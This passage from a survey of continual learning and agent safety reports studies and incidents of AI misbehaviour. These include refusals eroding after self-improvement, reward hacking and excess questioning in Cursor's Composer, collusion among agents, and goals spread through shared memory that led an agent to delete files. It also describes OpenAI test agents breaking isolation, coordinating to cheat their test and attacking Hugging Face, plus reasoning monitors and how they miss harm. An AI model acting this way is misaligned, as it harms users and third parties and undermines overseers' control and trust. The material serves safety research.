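| Used code | Qwen3-4B with DPO | 59.2% | 58.6% | 45.2% | 36.9% | 37.6% | 28.7% |
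| Used code | Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 57.3% | 41.4% | 32.5% | 26.8% | 22.3% | 17.2% |
| Correct | GPT-4.1-mini (OpenAI) | 32.5% | 26.8% | 19.7% | 22.3% | 26.8% | 25.5% |
| Correct | Qwen3-4B | 54.8% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 47.8% | 52.2% | 50.3% |
| Correct | Qwen3-4B with DPO | 62.4% | 52.9% | 43.3% | 52.2% | 44.6% | 49.0% |
| Correct | Qwen3-4B with GRPO | 59.2% | 52.2% | 55.4% | 52.9% | 52.2% | 45.2% |

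In the model trained with GRPO, code use fell from 57.3% to 17.2% and accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%, a loss of 22 correct answers. The untrained base model's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 50.3%, a loss of seven correct answers that could be due to chance. The fall in code use is much clearer than the fall in accuracy, because accuracy moves up and down between columns. Han and colleagues conclude that training a model towards a habit can make the later decline worse, because both trained versions started ahead of the base model and finished behind it. But the final gaps of 1.3 and 5.1 points are too small to settle this with 157 problems.

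Tool use is only a stand-in for a safety rule here, since nobody had forbidden the agents to reason without code and a wrong answer harmed no one. The sample prompt in the paper also tells the agent to maximise its reward and offers 1.2 points for a correct answer, even though the problem it shows is hard. If the agents saw that figure throughout, the expected gain from using code outweighed the points deducted for it only when code raised the chance of success by more than about 42 percentage points, so dropping it may often have been the right choice.

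The researchers report no comparison with an equally long history that taught nothing about tools, so the longer prompt may explain part of the decline. The experiment shows that small models can apply a lesson from a few easy tasks to tasks where it does not fit. It is weak evidence about whether a frontier model of 2026 would abandon a real prohibition, such as a rule against deleting customers' data. The next section covers the paper's other experiments, on groups of agents.

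### Safety before and after learning

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured safety more directly in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They looked for "misevolution", which is self-improvement that leads to unintended harmful behaviour, in an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow. The workflow is the sequence of model calls that produces an answer, which is part of the scaffold.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
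|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of software repairs | Refused requests for malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory of software repairs | Produced the malicious code | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Memory of past customers | Unsafe choices, average of the models tested | 0% | 71.8% |
| Workflow | Refused requests for malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow | Produced the malicious code | 54.4% | 83.1% |
| Tools the agent wrote itself | Unsafe handling of a later task, average of eight models | Not measured | 65.5% |

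**Weights.** The researchers tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and is rewarded for correct solutions. Safety scores fell in all of them. To track the decline, the researchers trained two models this way for 200 steps and gave them harmful requests every 10 steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually, although the self-made problems contained nothing openly harmful.

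Some of the starting models were base versions, which developers release without the training that teaches a chat model to refuse harmful requests, so they had weaker safeguards to lose than a commercial product has. A separate agent that operates a computer started out more cautious. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites, but after training on tasks chosen to match its growing skill, it no longer did either.

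A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion weights, worked through the same 50 software repairs three times and recorded in memory the strategies that had helped. With those notes in its prompt, it refused far fewer requests for malicious code, even though nothing in the repairs had rewarded writing it. But the new prompt was also longer and encouraged the agent to use its notes to complete the task, and these changes might weaken refusals regardless of what the notes contained.

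In a second memory test, the researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent six records of past successes and failures, followed by a new request. One medical agent's records favoured reassurance, so it told a user who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models of 2025 made unsafe choices in more than 60% of cases with the records and in none without them. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed worst and GPT-5 best.

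The researchers also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly became much less safe. In the preceding ten rounds, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund request, and it then began to treat refunds as the way to earn high ratings. This is only one simulated history with few test requests, but it shows that one event can change an agent's behaviour with no warning signs in earlier tests.

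In each of 25 cases, an agent wrote a tool for a harmless task and then received a similar but riskier task. For example, it might write a program that unpacks an archive, then use it on an archive built to overwrite files outside the chosen folder. Agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time. There was no comparison group that wrote a new tool each time, so this rate doesn't show how much of the danger came from reuse.

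**Workflow.** An optimisation program tried to improve a coding agent's test scores by rearranging its model calls. The winning workflow made three separate attempts at each problem and then combined them. The combining step tended to choose the most complete answer, even when the request was for malicious code. If each attempt independently refuses 36.3% of the time, all three will refuse only about 4.8% of the time. A combining step that always prefers code to a refusal would therefore produce a refusal rate close to the observed 5.6%. This explanation is only rough, because attempts at the same request are not truly independent, but it shows how refusals can become rarer without any change to the model.

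One objection is that researchers built the rewards in these tests to tempt the agents. This objection is reasonable for the customer cases. In one set of instructions that Shao and colleagues print, the simulated customer gives a high score only if the sales agent lies about the product, so an agent that learns to lie has learned what the researchers rewarded. The objection is weaker for the software repairs, the self-made coding problems and the optimised workflow, where the agents earned rewards only for ordinary coding. These results are better evidence that safeguards can weaken as a side effect, although the workflow agent started with a refusal rate that no provider would accept in a frontier model.

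### Learning agents beside frozen ones

A fall in safety scores after learning could have causes other than the learning, including chance. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) therefore paired each learning agent with a frozen one built on the same model. Both acted as a personal assistant with access to 89 files about a fictional person, including emails, calendars, and bank and health records.

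The learning agent first worked through five ordinary tasks. Depending on the test, it could revise its standing instructions, its procedures for handling memory, or its tools and skills, but never its weights. It received feedback on whether it had completed its tasks but not on whether it had acted safely. The researchers then switched learning off and gave both agents five new tasks, each of which an agent could complete safely.

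In the final tests, the learning agents completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the frozen agents. But the learning agents acted unsafely in 316 of 720 tests (43.9%), while the frozen agents did so in none. One learning agent had written a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. Others turned a shortcut from one task into a rule for all future tasks.

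The zero results from how the researchers chose the tests. They started with tasks that the frozen agent had handled safely, then rewrote each one up to five times, looking for a version that only the learning agent failed. The 43.9% therefore shows that such failures are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur in ordinary use.

The count across all versions tried is more informative. Learning agents failed on 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%) and frozen agents on 833 (24.3%). Learning added about eight percentage points to a failure rate that was high without it. Even this gap may be too large, because the rewriting was meant to find failures by the learning agents.

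| Final tests | Unsafe results by learning agents |
|---|---|
| Revised tools and skills | 55.8% |
| Revised standing instructions | 38.8% |
| Revised memory procedures | 37.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 30.0% |

These models are newer than those in the misevolution study, though none was the strongest available by October 2026. Kimi K2.5 also judged all the results, including its own, so its errors could affect every figure. The benchmark gives the best evidence so far that learning through text can make recent models less safe. It does not cover learning through weights. Each agent could also revise only one part of itself, whereas a commercial agent may be able to change several at once.

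### Reward hacking in a live product

Cursor's account of training Composer on its users' reactions shows that the loop also occurs outside the laboratory. Composer learned the two unwanted habits described earlier, issuing invalid commands and asking questions to put off risky edits. Both are cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

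Cursor ended the first habit by counting invalid commands as failures. The second habit, asking too many questions, grew because the reward did not penalize it. Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Cursor had not intervened. In this case, experience pushed the agent towards too much caution.

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. The model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects users' reactions and turns them into rewards. But real users notice when the work isn't done, while a simulated test just records a higher score when a model cheats. Jackson and colleagues compare each attempted hack to a bug report.

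This argument works for failures that users can see and dislike. Cursor's published measures include how often edits stay in the code and how often users send dissatisfied messages. An edit that works but contains a hidden security hole can do well on both. Similarly, a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. Jackson and colleagues limit their claim to rewards that capture what users want, but such rewards can still miss harm to other people.

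They also expect agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning only every few hours. Feedback will then be rarer but will cover finished work. This could raise *v*, the share of losses that reaches the agent, if users check the finished work carefully. It could also lower *v* if users no longer see the steps where the agent skipped a precaution.

Cursor's account is direct evidence that reward hacking happens in a commercial product that learns from its users. But both habits were ways of avoiding work, and the company published no safety scores, so the account doesn't show whether live training weakened Composer's refusals.

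### How learning can improve safety

A frozen agent may repeat a mistake until its provider releases a new version, while a learning agent can stop after one correction. For example, if the reviewer misses a type of security fault in April, it can save a note and catch the next one in May. The process that leads an agent to drop a precaution can also teach it to take one, if the feedback contains the right information. In the scanning example, the worker would learn to keep the scan if the company traced more than one in five faults back to the worker.

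Das and colleagues deliberately withheld safety feedback, so their results apply to agents that learn from task success alone. Many products may work this way, since users rate whether they got what they wanted. An operator who also penalised unsafe actions might get a different result, but the experiments provide little evidence about that.

Another advantage of learning through text is that people can read and delete it. In the customer cases, the models made no unsafe choices without their records, so deleting harmful records should restore the earlier behaviour, though anything useful in them would also be lost. Even a mild correction helped. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as reference material and decide for themselves, unsafe choices in those cases fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%. Changes to weights were harder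 to undo. Extra safety training raised one self-taught model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it taught itself.

People who can read an agent's memory may still be unable to predict its effects. For example, a note that refunds lead to high ratings may be accurate and look harmless. The agent's written reasoning can help by showing how the agent uses the note. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads the reasoning of Kimi K2.5 before its answer goes out. The monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs when the agent had revised its instructions or memory procedures, but only 54.8% when the agent had revised its tools. The rate was lower for tools because a fault in a tool's code may never appear in the agent's reasoning.

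## How behaviour spreads among agents that learn from one another

An agent can pick up a bad habit from another agent. Suppose one worker in the coding team notices that the reviewer never opens the test files, and starts submitting tests that check nothing. The second worker may soon do the same without having been rewarded for it. The habit can spread by several routes, which differ in speed and in the evidence they leave for an investigator.

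The simplest way for behaviour to spread is for one agent to observe another. If a worker agent sees a reviewer accept another worker's submission that relied on a trick, it can copy the trick on its next task. The operator's logs will contain both workers' actions, but neither agent wrote the lesson down, so an investigator has to infer from the order of events that the second worker learned from the first.

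The first worker might instead save a note in a file that the whole team reads. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* gives the everyday example of several Claude Code subagents sharing one file of project notes. A shared note takes effect as soon as another agent loads it, and it can influence agents that never worked alongside its author. People can read the note, but deleting it may not end its influence. If the second worker has already summarised it in its own file, the summary will remain. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, says that a deletion has to reach every copy derived from the original, and finds few guarantees of this in existing systems.

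A shared file can cause harm that nobody intended. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes an assistant that serves a research group and saves one member's crystallography methods in a common playbook. When a colleague later asks what the group is doing, the assistant summarises the playbook and reveals unpublished work. It saved the methods because they improved its results, and it could not tell which information was safe to share.

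Weight updates are the slowest way for behaviour to spread. A provider can train one model on the experience of many copies, as Cursor does with Composer. This takes hours or days, but the update then changes every copy at once, including copies that never encountered the situation that prompted it. The provider can keep the training data and the previous version, but nobody can tell what the model learned by reading the new weights. The data may not reveal it either. Zershaaneh Qureshi describes experiments in which one model learned another's preference for an animal by training on numbers the other had generated. The effect was strongest when both models came from the same base model, as copies of one product do.

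### A game in which agents copy success

Han and colleagues, whose tests of tool use appear in the previous section, also studied learning by watching. They had eight copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights, play a three-round game in which each agent chose every round whether to collude. Seven scenarios framed the choice differently, for example as sharing information or paying into a common pool. If enough agents colluded (2, 4, 6 or 8), each colluder's capital grew by 20%. If too few did, the colluders lost 20% of their capital, while agents that abstained kept what they had. After each round, all the agents saw everyone's choices and results. Their weights stayed fixed throughout.

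The researchers first trained some of the agents to prefer abstaining, using DPO or GRPO. At a threshold of 4, the collusion rate was 76.8% for the base model, 57.1% after DPO and 35.7% after GRPO. Training reduced collusion, but when collusion was easy, rates rose again over successive rounds. When it was hard, early failures led the agents to collude less, and collusion often fell almost to zero by the last round. The percentages are based on few choices, since one round of all seven scenarios contains only 56.

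In one game at threshold 4 with GRPO-trained agents, several agents first reasoned that abstaining was safest, but five of the eight colluded. In the second round, two of the cautious agents cited that result as a reason to expect more colluders. Seven agents colluded in that round, and all eight did in the third.

The payoffs make it possible to calculate where such a cascade should begin. Let *q* be the probability that enough of the other agents collude for an agent's own collusion to succeed. Then:

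*expected result of colluding = 1.2q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 + 0.4q*

Abstaining gives 1.0, so colluding is better whenever *q* is above one half. At threshold 4, an agent that colludes needs at least three of the seven others to join it. If each of the seven colludes independently with the same probability, at least three will do so more than half the time when that probability exceeds about 36%. At threshold 6, the agent needs at least five others, and the probability must exceed about 64%. These figures are calculated from the payoffs, not measured.

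| Threshold | Colluders needed among the other seven | Tipping probability if abstainers always keep 1.0 | Tipping probability if abstainers share in a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9% | 13% |
| 4 | 3 | 36% | 46% |
| 6 | 5 | 64% | 72% |
| 8 | 7 | 91% | 91% |

The paper describes the rules in two ways, and the last column follows its sample instructions, under which every agent receives 1.2 when collusion succeeds, including those that abstained. An agent then gains by colluding only when its own choice determines whether collusion succeeds, which raises the tipping probability at most thresholds.

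Under both versions, the base model and the DPO-trained agents were above the tipping point at threshold 4. The GRPO-trained agents were almost exactly at the tipping point under the first version and about ten points below it under the second.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the eight agents were copies of one model and read the same history. In the extreme case, the other seven always make the same choice, so *q* is the probability that they all collude, and the tipping point under the first version of the rules is 50% at every threshold. Copies that tend to choose alike therefore reach a high threshold more easily than the table suggests.

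Han and colleagues also varied the payoffs and found that they mattered less than the threshold. At threshold 6, the base model colluded more only with the largest prize, a payoff factor of 1.8 for success. This fits the arithmetic, because with that prize collusion is worthwhile even if success is only 20% likely, and the tipping probability drops from 64% to about 48%.

"Collusion" is a strong word for what the agents did. The sample instructions give them a choice of whether to invest in a shared public pool, with no indication that investing is forbidden or hurts anyone, so investing is sensible when enough others do. The game shows that a group's experience can override a trained preference within three rounds, but not that agents would join in something they had reason to think was wrong.

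In a second experiment, the agents could argue as well as watch. Eight agents spent six rounds negotiating a number, such as a city's night-time noise limit. Some were assigned to push it up and the rest to push it down, in splits from one against seven to seven against one. An agent counted as breaking its role if its proposal failed to move the number in its assigned direction. Agents broke their roles more often in lopsided groups, where the minority tended to give way to the majority. They also did so more often as the rounds went on, both with GPT-4.1-mini and with an untrained Qwen model.

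Agents trained with DPO to keep to their roles did so consistently, which counts against the paper's broader claim that this kind of training gives only fragile protection. The instructions also partly encouraged agents to give way, because they told each agent to maximise its reward, and an agent on the losing side could earn more by proposing what the majority wanted.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

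Learned cooperation more clearly harms others when the agents set prices, because customers pay more. Competing firms can keep prices high by agreement, which competition law forbids, or by each learning that undercutting the other is unprofitable. Economists call the second case tacit collusion, and competition law is hard to apply to it because there is no agreement to find.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would get there by themselves. Two simulated firms each used Q-learning to choose among 15 prices, and each saw only the prices from the previous round. The programs could not communicate, knew nothing about the market at the start and had no instruction to collude. The researchers measured the result on a scale from competition to monopoly:

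*profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*

Across 10,000 combinations of learning settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. The programs had learned to punish price cuts. If one cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and both then gradually returned to the higher level, so the firm that cut first lost more than it gained.

One objection is that such programs may charge high prices only because they have not learned that a cut would be profitable, which some economists call "collusion by mistake". Calvano and colleagues answered it by separately limiting two things that punishment requires, memory of past prices and concern for future profits. Programs with no memory of past prices made only modest extra profits. When the researchers made the programs give much less weight to future profits, the gain fell from over 80%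 to 16%. At the settings they studied most closely, both programs were also playing their best response to each other in about half the sessions, and in the rest they lost little profit by not doing so.

The time this takes is harder to defend, because at the middle of the range of settings the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle. At one price change a minute, that is about 19 months, during which costs, customers and rivals would have to stay the same. The programs take this long because of the shifting problem described earlier, in which neither can settle while the other is still experimenting. Calvano and colleagues chose slow learners to see where learning ends up. They report that prices start to rise long before the programs settle, but they still call the time scale an open issue.

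According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a program that also learns from what its other possible prices would have earned may end up at a different price level from one that learns only from its actual earnings. Most studies cover two firms, and theory and laboratory experiments with people suggest that collusion is harder with more firms. In Calvano and colleagues' simulations, collusion weakened with three or four firms but remained substantial.

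*Who Leads and Who Collects* cites a study of German petrol stations that had a single local rival. Profit margins rose when both stations used pricing software but stayed level when only one did. This suggests that the programs may have adapted to each other, but firms rarely disclose how their software works, so it may have followed fixed rules instead. The same paper cites research by Brown and MacKay in which prices rose for all sellers when some adopted faster pricing technology than others. Differences in speed could therefore explain some high prices that look like learned collusion.

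Language-model agents could avoid the long learning period, because they start with considerable knowledge of markets instead of random prices. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets of two and three firms and found prices above the competitive level. They also compared the models' written reasoning with their behaviour. The most collusive model reported its cooperative intentions accurately, but its reasoning did not match the structure of its decisions. The model whose reasoning matched best still kept prices above the competitive level in both two-firm and three-firm markets. Lee and Park conclude that monitoring the agents' reasoning is not enough by itself.

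Besides high prices, another possible result is a divided market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with lasting memory sold several products. The firms again did not communicate, but each specialised and so faced less competition.

Collusion may be less common outside the laboratory, where firms differ from one another. The economic model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that agents with unequal patience will find it harder to sustain high prices, because the less patient agent has more to gain from undercutting now. It is also unclear how much of their behaviour the language models learn during use. A model may avoid price cuts because of its original training, in which case a tester could find the tendency before release. If it learns to avoid them from a rival's reactions, the tester would have to include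 the rival in the test.

### Values that favour their own spread

The habits described so far spread because they were useful. In shared memory, some values may instead spread because of their content. In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen argues that an agent with long-term aims has a reason to make later agents share them, since those agents can carry on the work. An agent that merely prefers short file names has no comparable reason to pass that preference on. Over many sessions, aims that involve gaining influence should therefore become more common in a shared memory than other values, even if they were rare at first.

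Mallen's example is a model that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. Usually it does little about this, but now and then it leaves a note urging later copies to care more about it. As the notes accumulate, the concern grows stronger and might eventually motivate the copies to act against the developer. Tests before release would have shown that the model almost never behaved this way.

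In *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Mallen called the risk speculative and knew of no clear example at the time. A commenter on the Alignment Forum pointed out that without reinforcement learning during use, spreading values through memory seems to take more deliberate effort by the agent. The commenter found it slightly hard to imagine training producing a model with that kind of interest in influence, but still thought it quite plausible.

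*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites the "spiral personas", characters that chatbots took on in long conversations, as a real case of such spread. They persuaded users to call them up in new chats, pass on the prompts that produced them and post descriptions of them online. The case shows that a persona with an interest in its own survival can spread. But people did the copying, and personas that nobody copied would have gone unnoticed, so the case is weak evidence of how well such values spread compared with others.

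*Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence, using 11 leading models and 20 scenarios. In each scenario, one agent had a harmful or unwanted goal but lacked the tool, permission or opportunity to carry it out. A second agent, with neutral instructions and an unrelated task, then worked where the action was possible. It received only the first agent's memory. In one scenario, the first agent believed that a folder of documents was dangerous but could not delete it, so it left a note. The second agent, whose task was to save some code changes, found the note and deleted the team's only copy of its operating instructions.

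The second agent carried out the goal in 58% of runs when the first agent's instructions stated it outright, and in 18% when they described only what the first agent cared about. Every model passed on a goal in at least one scenario. The effect disappeared when the goal was removed from the first agent's instructions. Goals also persisted through 100 sessions of unrelated work and passed from weaker models to stronger ones. Screening the notes or removing the memory tool reduced the spread but didn't end it, partly because agents could write to ordinary files instead. Agents may also turn something else into a shared store, as OpenAI's agents did with a software registry in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

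These results show that an agent can acquire a goal through memory, but not where such a goal would originally come from, because the researchers planted it. Even the weaker instructions encouraged the agent to write the note to some extent. One set describes an agent that keeps notes on what its environment permits because it expects to meet similar environments again, which is close to suggesting the note.

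The 58% and 18% figures do not test Mallen's claim that influence-seeking goals spread best, because they combine goals such as self-preservation with others such as refusing legitimate requests. *Always-On Agents* reports that an evaluator's bias in shared records passed to later agents, and that no level of contamination was low enough to be safe. Ordinary errors can evidently spread through memory without any goal driving them, and they are probably a more common problem than influence-seeking goals for teams of agents in use today.

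### Why a group can fail when each agent passes

Testers who examine one agent at a time usually start it with no history and no partners. In a group, the agent acts on what its partners have done and written, so the test leaves out part of what determines its behaviour. This is true even if the agent's weights never change, as with Han and colleagues' agents.

Chance widens the gap when collusion succeeds only if enough agents join. Suppose it takes four agents in a group of eight, and each colludes 20% of the time when tested alone. If they choose independently, four or more will collude in the first round in about 6% of groups, and the members of those groups will then see that it works. At the GRPO-trained agents' rate of 35.7%, this happens in about 31% of groups. Groups whose agents have the same low individual scores can therefore develop very differently, and a single trial of a group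 may show only the harmless outcome. Individual scores can also overstate the risk of collusion, because at high thresholds agents that were willing to collude gave up when too few others joined.

When pricing programs keep prices too high, there may be no faulty agent. A program that matches its rival's price cuts and returns to a higher price when the rival does is behaving reasonably from its owner's point of view. Customers pay too much only because both programs do this.

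Small tests can miss harmful notes that are rare but still build up in a shared memory during deployment. Suppose one session in 1,000 leaves such a note. An evaluator who runs 500 separate sessions has about a 61% chance of seeing none. A company that runs 10,000 sessions a day will collect about ten a day, and every later agent may read them. The evaluator could fill a test memory with invented notes, but Redwood Research's post points out that this would not reproduce a memory built up over months as agents wrote notes, read them and kept the ones they found useful.

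## How roles are assigned and reassigned

The group effects described so far arose among agents whose jobs stayed the same. In many teams, jobs pass from one agent to another, and the procedure for reassigning them affects what each agent does, what it can learn and what an overseer can find out afterwards.

Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, treat role allocation as a function that takes an agent and returns its role. They call the allocation static if the designer fixes the roles before work begins, and dynamic if the agents choose or adjust them along the way. A dynamic allocation changes with time *t*, and an agent can hold different roles on different tasks, so the function becomes:

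*role = ρₜ(agent, task)*

On Monday, the function might return "worker" when given the first worker and fault 12. On Tuesday, it might return "reviewer" when given the same agent and fault 15. An agent that takes no part in a task has the role "none".

Replacing a strict reviewer with a lenient one changes the problem a worker faces, even if every agent is frozen, but frequent reassignment does not necessarily change it. Suppose one reviewer accepts 10% of untested changes, another accepts 60%, and the planner picks between them at random with equal probability for each change. Each untested change the worker submits then has a 35% chance of being accepted. The worker's problem is stationary even though its reviewer keeps changing, because the planner always chooses reviewers in the same way.

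### Four ways to fill a role

In the simplest procedure, one agent assigns the roles. Dochkina (2026) tested this with language-model agents in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*. A coordinator reads the task and gives every other agent a role and a phase of the work, and those agents then work in parallel. An overseer can read the whole assignment in the coordinator's plan before work starts, but has to compare the plan with what the agents produced to check whether they followed it.

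Agents can also choose their own roles, one after another. In Dochkina's version, agents act in a fixed order, and each reads the finished work of everyone before it, then picks a role or sits the task out. In the coding team, one agent might diagnose the fault, the next write a fix, and the next write a test, while the last might find nothing to add. The log records each choice next to the work that followed from it. However, the assignment is not complete until the last agent has acted, which is too late for an overseer to veto it.

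Bidding is a much older idea. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed a bidding procedure for networks of computers and demonstrated it in a simulated network of sensors that maps vehicle traffic. It has four steps:

1. **Announcement.** A computer with a task to hand out becomes the task's manager. It sends out a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain and a deadline. In the traffic example, a bidder must have a sensor and be in the manager's area.
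2. **Bid.** Each idle computer ranks the announcements it has received and bids on the one it prefers, giving its position and its sensors.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids and picks a winner, which becomes the contractor. It can award the task before the deadline if a satisfactory bid arrives.
4. **Report.** The contractor sends back partial or final results. The manager can end the contract early, which also ends any subcontracts.

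In this procedure, each role applies to a single contract, so a computer can manage one task while it works as a contractor on another. A contractor can also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager of those parts. If a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again. A manager can also skip the bidding and offer a task directly to a particular computer, which may refuse and give a reason.

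Every step produces a message with a contract number, so the messages show which computers could have been given the task as well as which one got it. But Smith left out a central register of contracts, partly to reduce the number of messages, so an overseer would have to collect messages from every computer. When a task is subcontracted, the original manager may receive a result that doesn't identify which computer did the work.

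*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adapts the same steps to language-model agents, whose bids include an estimated completion time, a confidence level and the resources needed. *COALESCE* (2025) warns that such bids may be hard to judge because a language model's skills are hard to quantify and its performance varies. A manager can check whether a computer has a sensor, but it can't check an agent's stated confidence in the same way.

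Choosing the most confident bidder also favours overconfident bids. Suppose four agents each succeed 70% of the time, and each states a confidence of 50%, 70% or 90% at random. At least one will claim 90% in about four cases out of five. The manager will then pick an agent that claims 90% and expect too much of it, even though the agents' claims are accurate on average.

Finally, a group can work without assigned roles. Dochkina tested two versions of this. In the broadcast version, all the agents announce the roles they intend to take, read one another's announcements and then make their final choices. In the fully autonomous version, they can read which roles agents took on earlier tasks, but they all choose at the same time without knowing the others' current choices. An overseer can read the stated intentions in the broadcast version, though an agent may then choose a different role.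 If the agents in an open conversation never name their roles, the overseer has to infer them from what each agent does.

### Dochkina's comparison

The four procedures that Dochkina reports in detail differ in what each agent sees before it acts. In a pilot, eight agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini worked on complex business tasks. A separate language model scored each result from 0.25 to 1 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness.

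| Procedure | What an agent sees before it acts | Model calls for *N* agents | Pilot score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing in turn | The finished work of earlier agents | *N*, one after another | 0.724 |
| Coordinator | The coordinator's plan | *N* + 1 | 0.640 |
| Broadcast | The other agents' intentions | 2*N* | 0.510 |
| Full autonomy | Roles from earlier tasks | *N*, all at once | 0.503 |

According to Dochkina, full autonomy did worst because agents duplicated one another's roles. For example, if four agents each choose at random among four necessary jobs, they will cover all four only about 9% of the time.

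In a later test on tasks with several dependent phases, 16 agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.875 when they chose roles in turn and 0.767 under a coordinator. Choosing in turn also scored higher with two open models, by 0.829 to 0.738 with DeepSeek v3.2 and by 0.800 to 0.713 with GLM-5.

Dochkina concludes that agents do better when they choose their own roles within a fixed order. But the agents that chose in turn could also read their predecessors' finished work, while those assigned roles by a coordinator worked at the same time and could not. None of the four procedures had agents work in turn on roles assigned by a coordinator, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from free choice.

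Free choice of roles did not help every model. In another test with eight agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles, while GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles. Dochkina interprets this as evidence of a threshold of ability below which agents need fixed roles. Two models are weak evidence for such a threshold, and GLM-5 had gained from choosing roles in turn, so its difficulty may lie in choosing without a fixed order to work in.

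The agents also rarely settled into lasting roles. Across the experiments, groups of eight produced 5,006 different role names, and groups of 64 produced 5,010. Having so many names makes the log harder to use, because an overseer can't look up what "the reviewer" did if no agent uses that name twice. The count probably overstates the variety of work, since agents can describe the same job in different words.

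The experiments covered eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. On simple tasks, groups of 256 scored about the same as groups of 64, and about 45% of the agents in the largest groups did not take part. In a separate test with 32 agents, the researcher removed agents or switched a quarter of them to another model, and quality recovered within one round. A group can evidently keep its output steady when its members change, so an overseer who watches only the output may not notice that different agents are now doing the work.

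These results need independent confirmation. The paper has a single author, all the tasks are artificial, and no person checked the scores. Dochkina acknowledges that language-model judges may prefer longer answers, and that the judge changed between series of experiments, though not within a series. The size of the study is also unclear, because the abstract gives 25,000 tasks but the table of experiments adds up to 20,810, which the paper elsewhere gives as the number of configurations.

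### Differences that nobody assigned

In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) studied how language models behave in a group when their instructions don't mention roles. Seven different models discussed a project, usually a food-delivery app with a €50,000 budget. Each model's instructions contained only its own name and the others' names. Two further language models labelled 13,786 messages from 208 runs for behaviours such as leading or agreeing, and a label counted only if both applied it.

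In the study, different models behaved less alike than copies of one model did, even with no instruction to specialise. The study compares agents by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two agents show the same mix of behaviours and 0 if they have none in common. The average was 0.56 in the mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of one model.

El Kandoussi argues that these differences come from the interaction, because only 4.2% of messages from agents working alone received a label for any of the behaviours, compared with 64.3% in the mixed groups. But an agent working alone has nobody to lead or agree with, so this control cannot rule out the simpler explanation that the models learned different conversational habits in training.

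Small changes to the instructions had large effects. The agents' similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.77 when they saw one another's real model names instead of neutral labels, and to 0.89 when they were given no instructions. A developer who edits a line of the prompt may therefore unintentionally change how a group divides its work.

The mixed groups also included an eighth model that returned an error message every time. Other agents responded to its absence in 6 of the 21 baseline runs. In eight of these responses they only remarked on it, in two an agent took over its work, and in three they redistributed the work. No procedure had called for these five reassignments, and an overseer could find them only by reading the conversation. The labelling models were not fully reliable at identifying responses to the failure. A human check of 609 messages found that they had mistaken messages addressed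 to the whole group for such responses, and El Kandoussi had to filter these out.

This study also has a single author, and it did not measure how well the groups did their work. Its "roles" are ways of behaving in a conversation and carry no duties. It shows that differences between agents can appear without being assigned and respond to small changes in the set-up, but it does not show that these differences amount to a useful division of labour.

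### An organisation that nobody planned

In July 2026 a much larger organisation formed among agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills and had meant to isolate from one another. About 1,200 of them found a shared place to leave messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about ways to cheat the test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff members wrote the account with the chief scientist of Redwood Research.

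Nobody had put any agent in charge. About ten hours after the message board began, a new agent joined, said that agents were duplicating too much work and started assigning tasks. It became one of the main coordinators and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of the total during its active periods. METR estimates that its share was closer to 20% on 9 July and 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. These figures are uncertain because they combine two ways of deciding which messages were assignments.

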